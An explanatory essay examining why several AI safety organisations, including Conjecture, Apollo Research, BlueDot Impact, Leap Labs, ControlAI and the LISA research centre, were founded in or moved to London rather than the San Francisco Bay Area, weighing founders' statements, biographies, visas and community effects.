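# Why AI safety founders chose London instead of the San Francisco Bay Area

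## The AI safety organisations founded in London and the Bay Area alternative

AI safety organisations are companies and nonprofits whose main purpose is to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Some do technical research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) or interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model). Some run evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. Others teach newcomers to the field or lobby governments. Their funding comes from grants, venture capital and contracts, and much of their work concerns frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. Since 2022 a cluster of these organisations has formed in London, which is a little surprising because the San Francisco Bay Area was an obvious alternative.

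The alternative to London was the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Berkeley and Silicon Valley. By 2021 OpenAI and Anthropic both had their headquarters in San Francisco, as did Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder. DeepMind, in London, was the major exception. The Bay Area's AI safety community was older than the labs. *The SF Bay Area*, an Alignment Forum wiki article last updated in September 2020, begins its history with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to study the dangers of superhuman AI. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, moved to Silicon Valley in February 2005 to be closer to its donors and to find staff and collaborators. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, followed from New York in 2013. In May 2016, 80,000 Hours, a British careers advice charity, decided to move there too,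 and by April 2017 its whole team had visas.

People in this community argued about the Bay Area almost from the moment it became the default. In 2018, one writer quoted in the Alignment Forum article thought moving there was among the best things a person could do about existential risk, because newcomers could work at like-minded organisations and meet people to start new ones with. Others complained that there was a lot of loneliness and that everybody was trying to see the same few well-connected people. 80,000 Hours, a British organisation that had moved there, returned to the UK in 2019, and Covid then scattered many of the rest. A founder in 2021 would still have expected to find the labs, money and colleagues in the Bay Area.

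### Four meanings of "chose London"

"Apollo chose London" can mean at least four things. One is that the founders started the organisation there. They may not have chosen between cities, because people may start something where they already live without comparing it with anywhere else.

Choosing London can mean moving an organisation there from another place. Moving costs money and disrupts people's lives, so a move is usually better evidence that London had something the leaders wanted. How much it tells us about San Francisco depends on where the organisation started. A move from Berkeley would be strong evidence about the two cities, but a move from Cambridge, about an hour away by train, tells us very little.

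Choosing London can mean that an organisation stayed when it could have left. The reason might be an advantage of the city, or only leases, work visas and children's schools. It can also mean that an organisation kept its head office in London while opening others. Its leaders are then deciding where to put particular jobs, and might well keep researchers in one city and lobbyists in another.

The table shows how these four senses apply to the main London cases, listed in order of founding as far as the dates allow. Sizes are the latest published figures, which come from different years.

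| Organisation | Founding date | Founders | Legal form | Work | Latest size and place | Sense of "chose London" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conjecture | March 2022, announced 8 April 2022 | Connor Leahy, Sid Black, Gabriel Alfour | British private limited company with venture capital | Alignment research, later also AI products | 21 employees in 2024, London; closing since March 2026 | Founding there, then staying |
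| BlueDot Impact | August 2022 | Dewi Erwan, Jamie Bernardi, Will Saunter | Nonprofit | Courses and grants for people entering the field | 20 staff, most in San Francisco and London | Moving there in 2023; head office left in 2026 |
| Leap Labs | 2023 | Jessica Rumbelow and a co-founder | American for-profit company with venture capital | Interpretability | Four staff in 2024; London and San Francisco | Founding there only in part |
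| ControlAI | 2023 | Andrea Miotti | British company limited by guarantee, with an American nonprofit | Campaigning and lobbying | At least nine staff; London and Washington | Probably founding there; keeping a London office while opening another |
| Apollo Research | Announced 29 May 2023 | Marius Hobbhahn and others | Project of an American charity; public benefit corporation from 2026 | Evaluations and research on deceptive AI | About 35 staff in London and Europe in mid-2026, plus American offices | Founding there; keeping the largest base there while opening others |
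| LISA | Opened September 2023 | James Fox, Mike Brozowski and others | Membership centre that charges long-term residents | Shared office and research centre | London | Founding there, with London as its purpose |

### Founded in London, more or less

Conjecture is the clearest case of an organisation that was founded in London and never left. Conjecture (2022) introduced the company as a for-profit alignment startup "located in London", and gave no reason for the location. Most of its founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an online collective that built open-source language models, so it had no office to inherit. Register data in Endole's *Conjecture Ltd* show that it was incorporated on 9 March 2022, with a registered office in Borough, just south of the Thames. By the end of 2024 it had 21 employees, four fewer than a year earlier, and its cash had fallen by 63 per cent to £2.86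 million. In March 2026 Connor Leahy announced that the project was drawing to a close. Conjecture's *Our Story* still describes a working team of researchers and engineers, so the text must predate the announcement. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* now lists him as that organisation's US Executive Director.

Apollo Research also had its staff in London from the beginning, but its legal structure was partly American. Apollo Research (2023) announced an organisation that would evaluate AI models for deception, meaning cases where a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. It had no charity of its own and operated legally and financially as a project of Rethink Priorities, an American research charity. This arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, gave Apollo American tax-exempt status. In January 2026, Apollo left its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, an American for-profit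 company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). Its leaders wanted to grow faster than they thought a nonprofit could, and to sell software that monitors AI agents.

Despite this, Apollo Research's largest group of staff is still in Europe. A job advertisement from mid-2026 put the company at about 35 people in London and the rest of Europe, with a San Francisco office just starting. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported that the San Francisco office had three people that month. The company's *About Apollo* page does not name a head office, so it does not confirm that the head office is still in London.

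Leap Labs shows a wider gap between where a company is incorporated and where its staff work. In its launch post, it described itself as a for-profit company incorporated in the US that planned to grow quickly and create jobs for alignment researchers. In a later advertisement, *ML Researcher*, it gave its base as London and San Francisco and expected the new researcher to work in London. The company was very small, with four teammates listed on its own page. Rumbelow and her co-founder chose the US as the legal home and London for at least some of the work, so Leap Labs is hard to count as a clear choice of either city.

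These cases suggest that where a founder registers a company reflects investors and tax more than where the founder wanted to live or hire. The location of the company's offices is therefore more relevant to why founders chose London.

ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to its *About Us*, it operates in Britain as a company limited by guarantee, the usual form for a nonprofit without shareholders, and in the US as a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may lobby freely. The page gives neither a founding date nor a city. Built In's *ControlAI*, a listing on a jobs site, gives 2023 as the founding year, and Idealist's *ControlAI* places the organisation in London. ControlAI says it began briefing the US Congress in mid-2025, so it probably started in London and expanded to Washington about two years later. Built In lists six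 employees, while ControlAI's own page names nine people and leaves out Leahy, so the true number is likely higher than both.

### Moved in, and out again

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, which grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi says that demand grew so sharply that running the courses pushed aside his own research, and that the founders set up a separate organisation in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. They moved it to London the following year.

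The timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* then runs the other way. BlueDot announced an expansion to San Francisco in 2025 and moved its headquarters there in 2026. It has 20 staff, most of them in the two cities, and plans to reach 50 within twelve months. (An older description by BlueDot Impact still has the headquarters in London. It also gives 5,000 people trained and $35 million raised, against more than 10,000 and $71 million on the current page, so the newer account should win.)

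BlueDot complicates the argument that founders preferred London to San Francisco. Its founders first chose London over Cambridge, which was not a choice between AI hubs. When they later had the money to choose between London and San Francisco, they put the head office in San Francisco and kept part of the staff in London.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began in Oxford, has since expanded into London, opening an office there in 2025. It tried out shared desks and networking events at the office, and for the first time ran cohorts of its three-month fellowship in both London and Washington. This was again a short move within southern England, and London was an additional office rather than a relocation.

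### What LISA is

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) housed several of the other organisations in the table. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who run it, opened the centre in September 2023 for individual researchers and small organisations. Its tenants included Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact. It also housed several training programmes, including ARENA, which teaches engineering skills for alignment research; LASR Labs, which runs supervised research projects; and the London extension of MATS, a mentored programme whose other office is in Berkeley. Researchers employed elsewhere also worked there, including people affiliated with Anthropic and the universities of Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh.

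LISA's founders wanted to help people who did well in MATS or a relevant doctorate but could still find no job, because existing organisations had few openings. Working alone was a poor substitute, since a lone researcher has nobody to criticise a new idea over lunch or help with a broken software package, and must set up a legal entity just to receive a grant. LISA offered desks at all hours, meals, visiting speakers, and help with immigration and housing, and it planned to act as a fiscal sponsor and formal employer. Short-term visitors could come free, while long-term residents paid rates that depended on their circumstances.

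LISA followed an American model. Fox and colleagues named Constellation and FAR Labs, two shared workspaces in Berkeley, as places of the same type, and complained that London had so far received little investment of this kind. They also addressed the worry that the British government's new AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI) might make LISA redundant. They replied that AISI tested frontier models while LISA housed more basic research, and that Apollo, a LISA tenant, was already one of AISI's partners.

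LISA's location doesn't help explain why founders choose London, since LISA was meant to be a London centre. Its opening date is more useful, because Conjecture and Apollo had both announced themselves, and BlueDot had been running for a year, before LISA existed. The shared office may have helped to keep such organisations in London or drawn later ones, but it can't have brought the first ones.

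### How much the list can show

The London group is small. The five organisations that publish headcounts have roughly ninety people in total, based on each one's latest figure, though these come from different years and some of BlueDot's twenty people are in San Francisco. The Bay Area also continued to attract founders. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang started the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022, the same year Conjecture was founded. The table shows that some people who could have started an AI safety organisation in the Bay Area started one in London instead, but without a full count for both places it can't show that London was catching up.

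The founders also knew each other, so the six organisations do not represent six independent decisions. Conjecture acted as fiscal sponsor in London for both MATS and ARENA, which later became LISA programmes. Adam Shimi, one of Conjecture's early staff, went on to ControlAI, as did Leahy. Ryan Kidd of MATS was on LISA's founding team, and its advisory board included Hobbhahn of Apollo, Rumbelow of Leap Labs and Bernardi of BlueDot, all of whom Fox and colleagues credit with a significant part in founding the centre. If one or two of the early founders had gone to Berkeley in 2022, some of the later organisations in the table might not have been founded in London.

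## What the founders have said about their location

Founders of AI safety organisations in London have written much less about the city than about their research plans, legal structures and worries about AI. They usually mention it only as an address in a launch post or job advertisement. The longest public argument for London comes from LISA, which had an interest in promoting the city because it needed to fill and pay for an office there.

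### Leahy, Hobbhahn and the others

Connor Leahy came closest to giving a reason of his own. The day after Conjecture published its launch post, the company took questions on the Alignment Forum in adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022). Ethan Perez asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley. Leahy talked mostly about research, saying that Conjecture would train its own large models and do more conceptual work. He then added that the company was for-profit and in London, and that "Not everyone lives out in the Bay", with a smiley. He may have meant that the founders already lived elsewhere, or that researchers who lived elsewhere needed an employer. The remark was a joke at the end of an answer about something else, so it's hard to infer much from it.

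In the same thread, Perez also asked whether staff could work remotely. Leahy replied that he strongly preferred to have everyone in one city, but that some staff wanted to spend a few months a year with their families abroad and others couldn't move to London. So not all of the team already lived there. Leahy also said that the founders had wanted a roughly eight-digit investment, and that Silicon Valley venture capitalists had set fewer conditions than the philanthropic funders. Conjecture therefore took Californian money and stayed in London, which suggests that its investors did not insist on a move.

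Leahy argued for London soon afterwards in an interview with The Inside View, a podcast about AI. He said he was glad that Redwood and Anthropic existed but thought they were pursuing similar research. Conjecture was trying something different, and in London it could hire "European talent that cannot come to the US". He argued that if alignment is very hard and nobody knows which approach will work, an organisation with different people and ideas adds more than another one like those already in Berkeley.

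This is the clearest reason any of the founders gave for their own organisation's location. But Leahy was also explaining to possible donors why Conjecture deserved money. He said that about one in three applicants had been really good and that he lacked the funds to hire the people he wanted. The advantages of London he described to donors may not be why he and his co-founders set up there.

Apollo Research's founders gave no reason for choosing London when they announced the organisation. They named the city as its base in the opening line of the post, then answered four questions they expected readers to ask, none of which concerned the location. The questions were how Apollo's approach differed from that of ARC Evals, a similar group in Berkeley; when it would start hiring; whether it would ever become a for-profit; and whether its research was dangerous. The founders did mention that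 they were starting with an unusually large team of eight, many of whom had worked together before. Such a group might well settle where most of its members already live, though the founders didn't say that this had happened.

According to an autumn 2023 profile in Prospect magazine, Marius Hobbhahn grew up in Nuremberg and moved to the UK to work on AI safety. The profile doesn't explain why he preferred Britain to California or whether he could have moved there instead. Apollo Research's job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, gives only practical details about location: the work was in person, the office shared a building with LISA, and the company could sponsor British visas.

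BlueDot Impact has moved twice and gave each move only a few words in its timeline. The staff held a farewell party at LISA's office in Shoreditch. In the invitation, *BlueDot Leaving Party*, they said that after three years of working from LISA, most of them were going to San Francisco to build the new office, and they thanked everyone.

BlueDot Impact's *Head of Operations*, an advertisement for someone to set up the San Francisco headquarters, hints at a motive. BlueDot planned to grow from eight people to more than 25 within a year, and to host 10 to 20 entrepreneurs at a time while they started new AI safety and biosecurity organisations. Having funders and labs nearby would probably help such a programme, but that is an inference from BlueDot's plans, as the advertisement does not explain the choice of city.

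Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs helped write LISA's announcement, so she presumably agreed with its case for London, but that case was for a shared research centre, not her own company. In describing itself, Andrea Miotti's ControlAI gives no reason for its location.

Some of the same people have been more willing to explain why they opened offices elsewhere. In its May 2026 update, Apollo Research said it was opening a Washington office because the US government had become much more interested in its work. It gave no such reason for its San Francisco office in the same update. AISI, which is based in London, said in *Announcing our San Francisco office* that it wanted to hire more good people, work closely with the American AI Safety Institute, and have more contact with other AI researchers. Leahy, now ControlAI's US director, said in a Modern CTO podcast interview, *Confronting Plummeting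 Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, that he now works in politics and talks to politicians almost every day, which is reason enough to be in Washington.

People who open a second office usually have to justify the cost to their staff and funders, but nobody has to justify staying in a city where they already live and work. The founders' silence about London is therefore weak evidence that some of them never compared it with San Francisco.

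### LISA's five reasons

The exception to all this brevity is the announcement in which Fox and colleagues argued that London was an ideal location for a new AI safety research centre. They gave five reasons:

1. London is the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI labs have offices. Their examples were Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.
2. London has a concentration of researchers and software engineers whose skills are underused. Many want to contribute to AI safety but can't or won't move to the Bay Area because of visas, partners, family or culture.
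3. The British government has shown that it cares about AI safety. It hosted the first AI safety summit, set up AISI and made its immigration requirements favourable to researchers. Policymakers and researchers are also within thirty minutes of one another.
4. Transport is easy. Researchers from the US, Europe and the rest of Britain can use LISA as a short-term base while they visit companies, universities and officials in and around London, or elsewhere in Europe.
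5. Training programmes bring regular cohorts of scholars and mentors to the city. These include ARENA, LASR Labs, the London extension of MATS, and PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings people from other sciences into AI safety.

Fox and colleagues said that the training cohorts came to London because of the other four advantages, particularly because British immigration requirements were easier than American ones. The cohorts could still have become a reason to choose London for later founders, who would find newly trained people to hire there. Immigration is part of three of the five reasons, as a barrier that keeps people out of the Bay Area, as a British government policy, and as the main cause of the training cohorts. The five reasons do not include salaries, rents or time zones.

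Hobbhahn, Rumbelow and BlueDot's Jamie Bernardi all helped to write the announcement, so the list is the nearest thing to a joint statement by London's founders. But they were discussing where to put a shared research centre, and their own organisations were already in London by then.

### Why these statements can mislead

LISA was looking for money and members when it published the list. In the same announcement, Fox and colleagues invited readers to support the project and encouraged researchers and organisations to apply for space. They therefore picked the points most likely to persuade a donor or prospective tenant, and had no reason to list London's disadvantages. The five reasons may still be true, and Fox and colleagues may sincerely believe them.

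Founders also tend to explain a choice after it has worked out, using facts that they couldn't have known when they made it. LISA opened in September 2023, but two of the facts that its founders cited about the British government date from that November, when Britain hosted the summit and announced its AI Safety Institute (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The founders could have known that the summit was coming, since the government had announced it in June, but they can't have chosen London because of an institute that hadn't been announced yet.

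Later accounts may be even less reliable, because the idea that AI safety has a home outside California is now familiar. On 16 July 2026 *Nature* published an article headlined "A global capital for AI safety is emerging — and it's not in Silicon Valley". Founders who talk to journalists after such coverage can use it as a flattering explanation for choosing London.

A more serious problem is that anyone who interviews founders in London will mostly hear from people for whom London worked. A researcher who looked only at organisations headquartered in London would have included BlueDot in 2024 but would miss it in late 2026. They would also miss AISI's departing chief scientist, who is moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons and plans to start a nonprofit for alignment research there. In *Reflections on AISI*, which announced the move, the chief scientist called the institute a favourite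 job and wrote that the original reasons for joining it still held.

Investors have noticed something similar among ordinary European start-ups. Ben Fletcher, a partner at the venture capital firm Accel, has seen many of them move to the US once they reach $10 million or $20 million in revenue, according to Fortune (2025). Another investor in the article cited BusinessObjects, a software company that Bernard Liautaud co-founded in France and later ran from California, where the people who had built it stayed. AI safety organisations rely largely on grants, so Fletcher's revenue figures don't apply to them. But if the most successful organisations are also the most likely to leave, looking only at those still in London will make the city seem better than it is.

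The sample also leaves out founders who never came to London. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, named METR in Berkeley and Apollo in London as two specialist groups that test AI models for particular dangers. Apollo's founders compared themselves with METR, formerly ARC Evals, in 2023. If an Apollo employee said that an evaluations group has to be near AISI, METR's continued presence in Berkeley would count against the claim, but interviews with Londoners would not reveal this.

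Because of these problems, it helps to separate stated reasons, which a founder or organisation gave in public, from structural reasons, which are conditions such as visa law or pay that would favour one city whether or not a founder mentions them. Leahy's remark about European talent was a stated reason that pointed to a structural one, since American visa rules also affected founders who never mentioned them.

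Founders' stated reasons for choosing London don't always match their actual ones. A founder might talk about access to government when a partner's job settled the matter. Someone who assumed they couldn't get an American visa might never have considered San Francisco, and so would never mention visas when asked about London. Structural reasons are easier to check because there are records of laws and salaries, but those records can't show whether a particular founder cared about them.

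### Three tests for a proposed reason

Each reason that people propose for the choice of London, stated or structural, can face three questions:

- Did the condition exist when the founders started the organisation?
- Does it favour London over Paris, Zurich or New York, as well as over the Bay Area?
- Did the founders' behaviour change when the condition changed?

It makes sense to start with dates, which are usually easy to find. A condition that arose after an organisation opened may help explain why its leaders stayed, but not why they started there. LISA's shared office, for example, came too late to attract Conjecture but could have attracted a company that began in 2024. Founders also act on what they expect, so a policy that the government had announced but not yet carried out could have influenced them.

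Many arguments for London are really arguments against California, so it matters how London compares with other cities. Europeans who can't get into the US could in principle work in Paris or Zurich, so Leahy's point about talent favours much of Europe over the Bay Area, not London in particular. If LISA is right that London is the only city outside the Bay Area with offices from all the major labs, that is a reason to prefer it to Paris, but not to the Bay Area, which has those labs too. Someone who wants to be near several labs without needing an American visa has a fairly good argument for London in particular. Fox and colleagues didn't put it that way, but it is probably the best version of their case.

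Some stated reasons fit almost any city. LISA's founders gave talent as a reason to be in London, and AISI gave it as a reason to open in San Francisco. Government links are not unique to London either. FAR.AI, the American organisation behind one of the shared offices in Berkeley that LISA took as a model, opened its first office abroad in Singapore. According to *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, a 2026 announcement, it had already worked with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and had research ties with a university institute there.

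Changes in behaviour are the most informative evidence, but also the hardest to interpret. BlueDot raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, when it also announced its expansion to San Francisco. A shortage of money may have kept it in London until then. Alternatively, BlueDot may have outgrown its old plans, or its new donors may have preferred California.

Apollo Research's job advertisements raise the same difficulty. In late 2025, the company advertised jobs for researchers and engineers in London. In a later post, it opened every role in both London and San Francisco. In 2026 it also became a public benefit corporation, developed a security product and, according to its published timeline, announced a pilot in which six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Any of these changes could have made a San Francisco office more useful, and the advertisements don't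 show which one did. Staying put after conditions get worse doesn't prove much either, because moving an organisation is expensive.

Apollo's founders announced the organisation on 29 May 2023, about five months before the British government announced AISI, which is evidence against the claim that they chose London to be near the institute. They may have expected the government to become more involved. They wrote in their announcement that they wanted to work with policymakers and help draft auditing rules, but they didn't mention the British government.

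Comparing London with other cities gives the claim more support. In November 2023, neither Paris nor Zurich had an institute like AISI, and the Bay Area was far from the new American one. Apollo's later behaviour also gives the claim some support. When American officials became more interested in its work, Apollo decided to open an office in Washington, so its leaders evidently think it worth having some staff close to a government. But the Washington office was for policy work, and Apollo continued to advertise its research jobs in London and San Francisco. AISI can't be the reason Apollo started in London, but it could be one reason Apollo stayed, since the two were working together by the time LISA published its announcement.

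## Family, friends and where the founders already lived

The simplest explanation for London is that the founders, or the people they wanted to work with, already lived there, but the founders' biographies only partly support this. Some had spent years in Britain before they founded anything, while others came from Germany and Italy and moved to London. The explanation would also account for how little the founders have said about the choice.

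### Founders who were already in Britain

The explanation fits BlueDot Impact best. Dewi Erwan comes from Wales, according to MATS's short profile *Dewi Erwan*. The Org's staff profile *Dewi E* lists an engineering degree from Durham University in 2019 and a master's in risk from Durham in 2020. Erwan then ran Effective Altruism Cambridge, according to the notes for Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many people in AI safety came to the field through it. By August 2022 BlueDot's reading groups had been running in Cambridge for about a year, so starting the organisation in California would have been odd.

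Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs was also in Britain, though a long way from London. She took a master's and a doctorate in computer science at the University of St Andrews in Scotland and worked there as a research scientist for three years, according to The Org's *Jessica Rumbelow*. She held a post in the university's effective altruism society. In autumn 2022 she joined MATS, where she and Matthew Watkins published research on strings of text that make language models behave strangely. The research was titled "SolidGoldMagikarp", after one of the strings, according to MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow*. It attracted a lot of interest, and she raised the money for Leap Labs soon afterwards.

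Her co-founder, Jugal Patel, studied business at San Francisco State University and lives in San Francisco, according to The Org's *Jugal Patel*. Leap Labs has bases in London and San Francisco, where its two founders live, and this probably explains the split better than any comparison of the cities would.

### Founders who moved to London

Connor Leahy is the hardest founder to explain by where he already lived. In 2019 he was a student at the Technical University of Munich, as he recalled in TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. He then worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, until October 2021, according to his speaker biography at Imagination in Action. *Portrait of Jonas Andrulis, founder of Aleph Alpha* (Lüber, 2024) places that company in Heidelberg. Conjecture was a registered London company about five months after Leahy left. Unless he had been working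 for Aleph Alpha from abroad, starting where he already lived would have meant starting in Germany. Leahy is also German-American, so American visa rules may have been less of an obstacle for him than for the Europeans he wanted to hire.

Leahy's collaborators may have influenced his choice more than where he already lived. Some EleutherAI members were gathering in London, where Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, recruited much of its early team from the collective. Conjecture could also hire researchers who were already nearby. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), one of them recalls having a fellowship at Sussex and a postdoctoral job at Oxford before joining the company. It is hard to tell how much these people drew Leahy to London and how much Conjecture drew them.

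Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, went to school in Turin, then took a first degree at Nottingham and a double master's at the London School of Economics and Peking University. The Org's *Andrea Miotti* lists him as a technology policy consultant in Brussels until June 2022, when he became Conjecture's head of strategy and governance. He probably returned to London for that job, and he stayed where he was working when he started ControlAI the following year.

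Apollo Research was similar. Marius Hobbhahn had moved from Germany to Britain to work on AI safety, but at least one of his founding team was already in London for another reason. Dan Braun, Apollo's lead engineer, had worked on interpretability at Conjecture, as he says in *About me*. Several other interpretability researchers left Conjecture in the months after it changed its research direction in late 2022. An engineer who lives in London and wants to continue the same research with some of the same people has an obvious reason to prefer a new employer there to one in Berkeley.

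Conjecture's location is therefore unusually important. The company brought Miotti to London, or back to it, and employed people who later worked at Apollo. That the founders already lived in London is a good explanation for ControlAI and a fair one for part of Apollo, but largely because Leahy and his co-founders had chosen the city a year or two earlier. Their choice needs a different explanation.

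### What it costs to move

A partner with a good job is probably the strongest tie. Founders often earn little at first, so the partner's salary may pay the rent. Moving abroad puts that salary at risk when the household most needs it, and the partner may not have the right to work in the new country. Parents would also have to find new schools and childcare, and would often lose the help of grandparents. A 23-year-old founder without a partner or children has much less to give up.

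Advocates of more AI safety centres base much of their argument on people who cannot move. Many jobs in the field require living in one of a few cities, so an experienced engineer in Seattle, for example, may have to choose between changing career and keeping a settled family life. A local shared office would let that engineer move into AI safety without relocating, and would-be founders who can't move would have some colleagues there to argue with. LISA's founders made the same point about London when they listed partners and family among the reasons skilled people don't go to the Bay Area.

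I'd expect this to explain London's staff better than its founders.

Most of the founders were young and early in their careers. Hobbhahn was 27 when Prospect interviewed him in autumn 2023, and Erwan had finished his master's only two years before BlueDot began. Leahy told TIME that GPT-2 had made him stop believing he had time for a normal career and a family. Professional profiles rarely mention partners or children, so some founders may have had family reasons they never made public.

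Friends and former colleagues are more likely to tie young founders to a city. People usually start an organisation with someone whose work they have already seen, often in a previous job, a student group or a training programme. If both already live in the same city, it is easiest to stay there. London had plenty of potential partners of this kind. Of 1,163 people in a 2020 survey of effective altruists, 100 lived in the Bay Area, about 80 in London and about 50 in Oxford, an hour from London by train.

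Ties like these can also weaken quickly. BlueDot Impact had seven people when it advertised its expansion to San Francisco in *Work with us*, and most of the staff moved there. Seven people can agree to move together and keep their working friendships, which is much harder for a company of thirty-five.

### Whether a separate city protects independent judgement

Some people in the field think a second centre is good for research, whatever brought the founders there. They worry that researchers who work, live and go to parties with the same few hundred people will come to share opinions about which problems matter and which approaches are hopeless. Disagreeing is also socially harder when the colleague who thinks an idea is silly is a housemate, or a friend of the person who decides on grants.

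Many of the Bay Area's AI safety researchers belong to the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, an online forum about clear reasoning and the dangers of AI. In 2020 one member estimated that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the area before the pandemic, and counted about 30 shared houses in Berkeley. Another member felt unable to speak honestly with anyone in Berkeley outside the community. Others have complained of a clear social ranking, in which access to the best shared offices shows who belongs to the inner circle.

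These pressures might be weaker in London, where researchers can more easily spend their evenings with people who work in other fields. Supporters of having more AI safety centres also say that the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities, and that arguing with each other improves the work of both. Leahy relied on much the same reasoning when he argued for funding Conjecture.

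But London's founders also know each other, and they read the same forums as people in Berkeley. Their opinions are also less distinctive than the argument requires. In January 2024 Leahy called for a moratorium on the largest AI training runs, which governments would enforce through an international cap on computing power. This was far from what the frontier labs wanted, but MIRI, in Berkeley, was also calling for a halt. Where the two communities differ, it may be because of who chose to live in each place. People who dislike the Bay Area's assumptions have a reason not to live there, and they would probably have disagreed with those assumptions wherever they lived.

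Researchers everywhere can use an unusual idea from a London organisation, but the founder alone has to manage with fewer funders and colleagues nearby. Independence is therefore a better reason for a donor to fund a second centre than for a founder to start one.

### The case for concentration

LessWrong's revival illustrates what its members gained from living close together. Two people who knew each other socially in the Bay Area planned it, and one of them thinks the other committed to the project around a New Year's party at the end of 2016. Living in the same city also made it easy to meet the site's other stakeholders. But the planner who gave this account had done the groundwork while living in Texas, and he wasn't sure how much worse video calls would have been.

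In a city with many AI safety organisations, a researcher whose project fails can join another organisation without moving house, and a manager can hire someone whose work a friend has seen. This makes it less risky to join a new organisation that may close within two years. People can also hear over lunch which team is about to hire, or that an experiment failed, months before anyone writes it up.

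These benefits grow with the number of people in a place, which makes an established centre hard to leave. MIRI considered moving to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire in 2020. One employee and their housemates went through the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire. The employee disliked living in the Bay Area and would have moved everyone to Oxford if it could be done by magic, but still recommended staying because an attempt to move might break up the community.

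In 2022 one effective altruist pointed out that nobody had planned the movement's two main centres. Its founding philosophers lived in Oxford, and some of its early American members happened to be in the Bay Area. The writer argued that the American centre should shift to the East Coast, which has more leading universities and is closer to Europe, but allowed that existing AI safety organisations might be best placed in the Bay Area. One person replied that the case for keeping the main centre near the labs was overwhelming for anyone worried mainly about AI. Another disagreed, pointing out that DeepMind was mostly outside the US.

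Working in a new city is therefore hardest for the first founders there. Conjecture had few neighbours in early 2022, and its staff partly made up for this by spending a month in the Bay Area that year, meeting researchers and raising money. On one day, about eleven of them worked from a shared office in Berkeley. By autumn 2023, Apollo was sharing a building in Whitechapel with several other AI safety teams. Someone founding an organisation in London by then had colleagues nearby and other employers to fall back on, both of which Leahy had mostly lacked when he started Conjecture.

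### Geoffrey Irving's return to the Bay Area

Family ties can also take a founder out of London. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's departing chief scientist, gave them in 2026 as his reason for moving back to the Bay Area, where he will start his alignment nonprofit. He had left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023. *Reflections on AISI* contains no complaint about London or the institute. In it, he says he has mixed feelings about leaving and will continue to advise AISI, and he encourages experienced researchers to apply for his job.

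Irving also wrote about groupthink, but he attributed it to employers rather than cities. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside companies that build AI, because they have the best models and the most computing power. He now calls this "a bad take". He argues that these companies' safety teams tend to stay within a narrow range of strategies, partly because they concentrate on work that only a company can do and partly because of culture and groupthink. Irving held the earlier view while working for DeepMind, a London lab, so distance from California had not kept him from holding it.

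He plans to pursue several approaches to alignment at a new, independent nonprofit in the Bay Area, and evidently thinks he can do so near the labs. He gave no research reason for the location. If his family reasons had favoured London, he might well have started the nonprofit there.

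## Researchers trained at DeepMind and in London's safety programmes

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and kept it in London after Google bought it in 2014, although moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View would have been natural. According to Ahmed's Fortune article, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (2026), Hassabis felt like a bit of an underdog and wanted to show that Britain could do it, but his main reason was that he "knew there was the talent here". He thought the US was overlooking these people, so he expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for four or five years. He also thought that the people building AI shouldn't all come from 20 square miles of the US.

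Hassabis was looking back on sixteen years of success, so his account may be neater than his thinking was at the time. Even taken literally, it explains little about why AI safety founders chose London. Four or five years from 2010 is about 2015, long before Conjecture, and Hassabis said that American investors and technology companies have since noticed London's talent and invested there. If founders in 2022 had a hiring advantage, it must have come from how DeepMind had changed the city by then.

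A possible argument for choosing London is that DeepMind brought together many AI researchers there. AI safety organisations could hire some of them, and would compete with fewer employers than in the Bay Area.

London has many AI researchers. DeepMind employs around 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, though not all of them do research. DeepMind didn't create all this talent, which Hassabis says was there before he was. Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, cited Britain's talent and leading universities when the company explained its plans for London in February 2026. It matters little to someone hiring whether DeepMind trained these researchers or only gave them a reason to stay. It is less clear whether they would leave DeepMind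 for a small safety organisation.

### Where Conjecture and Apollo found their staff

Conjecture's early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, and in its launch post the company also mentioned independent researchers but not DeepMind. EleutherAI was almost the opposite of DeepMind as a place to learn. Its members worked in public, and *EleutherAI* (2022), their own account of the collective, lists attracting people from non-traditional backgrounds as a benefit of this. People could become good at training language models there from any city, without a doctorate or a job at a lab. Conjecture later wrote that its first members came from around the world to a tiny coworking space in central London.

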